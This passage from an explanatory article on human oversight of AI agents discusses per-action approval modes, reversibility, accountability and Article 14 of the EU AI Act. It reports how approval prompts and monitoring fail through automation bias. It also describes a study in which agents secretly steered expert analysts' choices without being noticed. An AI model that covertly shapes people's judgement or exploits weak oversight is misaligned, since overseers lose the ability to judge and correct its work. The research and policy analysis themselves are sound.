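A mode that covers a whole session applies the same approval rules to a corrected typo and a change to a live database. Some users in Anthropic's article work around this. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, normally uses auto mode but approves each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands outright, including recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it.

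Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, built a prototype that chose the mode separately for each action. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack.

Whether an action needs a person involved depends mainly on whether someone can undo it, how many people or systems it affects, and how easily someone can check the result.

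| Action | Can someone undo it? | How far does it reach? | How easy is it to check? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file under version control | Yes | The project | Easy, from a list of changes | Review the finished work |
| Delete merged local branches | Usually | One machine | Easy | Automated check |
| Delete branches on a shared server | Perhaps not | The whole team | Hard, since lost work may go unnoticed | A person approves a list of names |
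| Email a customer | No | Outside the company | Easy before sending | A person approves the text |
| Change production infrastructure | Sometimes | Every user of the service | Hard | A person approves the plan and each change, after a trial on a copy |

Being able to undo a change helps only if someone notices the mistake while a good copy still exists, so an edit that is easy to reverse but hard to check can do lasting damage.

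Sources differ on what to do when an agent's work is hard to check. An engineer at the software company Ninox argues in TechRadar's *Work as you know it will be a relic of the past* that a task needs more human oversight the more serious a mistake would be and the harder the result is to verify. Mondaq's *AI Agents Shouldn’t Go Where Humans Cannot See* makes nearly the opposite point about the most complex agents, which work too fast and with too much data for people to understand what is happening in time to act. People asked to approve these agents' actions would do so without being able to judge them.

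The second argument is right about approval prompts, but a person can often still help by making the action easier to check first, either by having the agent list what it will delete or by having it try the change on a copy. If the action can't be made easier to check and the damage would be permanent, it is safer to deny the agent the access it would need.

We can use the cost model to estimate what might be gained by choosing a mode for each action. Suppose ten of the 200 actions are hard to undo and account for 0.3 of the 0.4 expected dangerous ones. Auto mode checks all 200, and a person also spends a minute reading each of the ten, catching 80% of the dangerous ones that auto mode misses. About 0.02 dangerous actions then get through, compared with 0.04 for auto mode alone, and the person spends ten minutes reading. If each dangerous action that gets through loses ten hours, adding the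 person reduces the expected loss only from 0.45 to 0.36 hours. If each loses 100 hours, the expected loss falls from 4.4 to 1.9 hours.

This depends on picking the right ten, which is hard when a command's text doesn't reveal its effects, as with `make clean`. A person also has to review the ten carefully, but in Yan's study, filtering out the harmless requests didn't make people stricter about the rest.

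The classification matters more as agents spread beyond programming. Programmers can undo much of an agent's work through version control, but there is no equivalent for a sent message. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The company's published safety data cover only Claude Code.

### The case for keeping a person in charge

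There are reasons besides catch rates to want a person to decide. Someone harmed by a decision may want an explanation from a person who had the authority to decide otherwise, and a classifier can't give one. Kunsman made a similar point about his own work with agents, saying, "Ultimately, you’re still responsible for what happens."

The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research* describes an essay warning of a "responsibility gap", in which heavy reliance on agents leaves no one clearly responsible for errors, biased outputs or fabricated information.

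But naming a person doesn't necessarily close that gap. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A user who has clicked through 200 prompts fits this description well. The record shows that they approved the harmful command, although the design gave them little chance of spotting it. An organisation can fairly hold someone responsible only if it gives them enough time and information to refuse.

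People may also gradually lose skills when they delegate work to agents. The Hastings Center essay warns that automating routine research could weaken the training of future scientists. Feng and colleagues recommend keeping the user as an operator or collaborator when the user is trying to learn, even if the agent could do the whole task. An organisation that delegates all its routine work may eventually have few people who can review the difficult work. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical positions have made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring as agents do more, though this doesn't show that anybody's skills have declined.

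In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) cites his own research showing that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them think through a problem. When a system that gave direct answers later gave bad guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

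The argument for human control assumes that the person's judgement is their own. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, Anthropic, October 2026) tested that assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Each used Claude Code to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or discontinue it.

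The analysis involved four decisions with two defensible options each. For example, participants could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs. Participants didn't know that a coin flip had set which option their agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its assigned side, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

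Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, participants who had taken a side before the agent made its case switched in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other option and in 6% when it agreed with them.

The agent's lean had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). However, the earlier choices had already shaped the numbers behind the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agents' assigned leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. If a person makes only the last decision, the agent may have largely settled it already. This is a reason to involve people while the plan is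 still a draft, when they can still ask why the agent prefers one measure over another.

Most participants didn't acknowledge the agent's influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Both options in this study were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. A participant with no strong view could reasonably accept a good argument from the agent, as they might from a colleague. The concern is that one model's preferences could tip thousands of analyses in the same direction, and the analysts' own accounts wouldn't reveal it.

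The study covered a single task with agents instructed to take sides, and the team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Still, the effect on the four analytical decisions was 72 percentage points, too large for these weaknesses to explain easily.

Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent. Mediafax reports that their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 analysts who used one, and that six of the 11 made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50. The 11 were less experienced on average and had chosen not to use an agent, so the comparison can't establish that the agent helped. If it did, an organisation that banned agents to protect its experts' independence could end up with slower and worse analyses.

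It may be better to have people write down their own view and reasons before seeing the agent's, so that any later change is visible. But this probably wouldn't prevent deference, judging by the 60% who switched.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of July 2026). A provider is the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name.

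Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and Annex I covers AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally qualify as high-risk, but one that tidies branches in a code repository would not. According to *Article 14* on a reference site for the Act, the requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

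The oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. As far as is appropriate, the provider must enable the people responsible to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
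- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

A routine approval click would probably not satisfy this. Suppose a recruitment agent shows a recruiter a name and a score and asks them to approve each rejection, hundreds of times a day. The recruiter can refuse, which covers part of the fourth item. But the prompt doesn't explain how the agent reached the score or when its scores are unreliable, and it doesn't help the recruiter notice when they have stopped thinking about their answers.

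The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, either. A largely autonomous system could comply if trained staff could follow its work, understand its output, reverse its decisions and stop it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

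It is less clear who must ensure that oversight works in practice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes an asymmetric division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. Article 14 requires the provider to *enable* awareness of the bias, but the deployer decides how many cases a recruiter handles in an hour.

Awareness may also be a weak remedy. Most analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' study followed the agent without mentioning it, and a recruiter could sincerely describe a rejection as their own decision too. An employer could learn more by mixing a few clearly wrong recommendations in with the real ones, without letting them affect any applicant, and counting how many the recruiters overturn.
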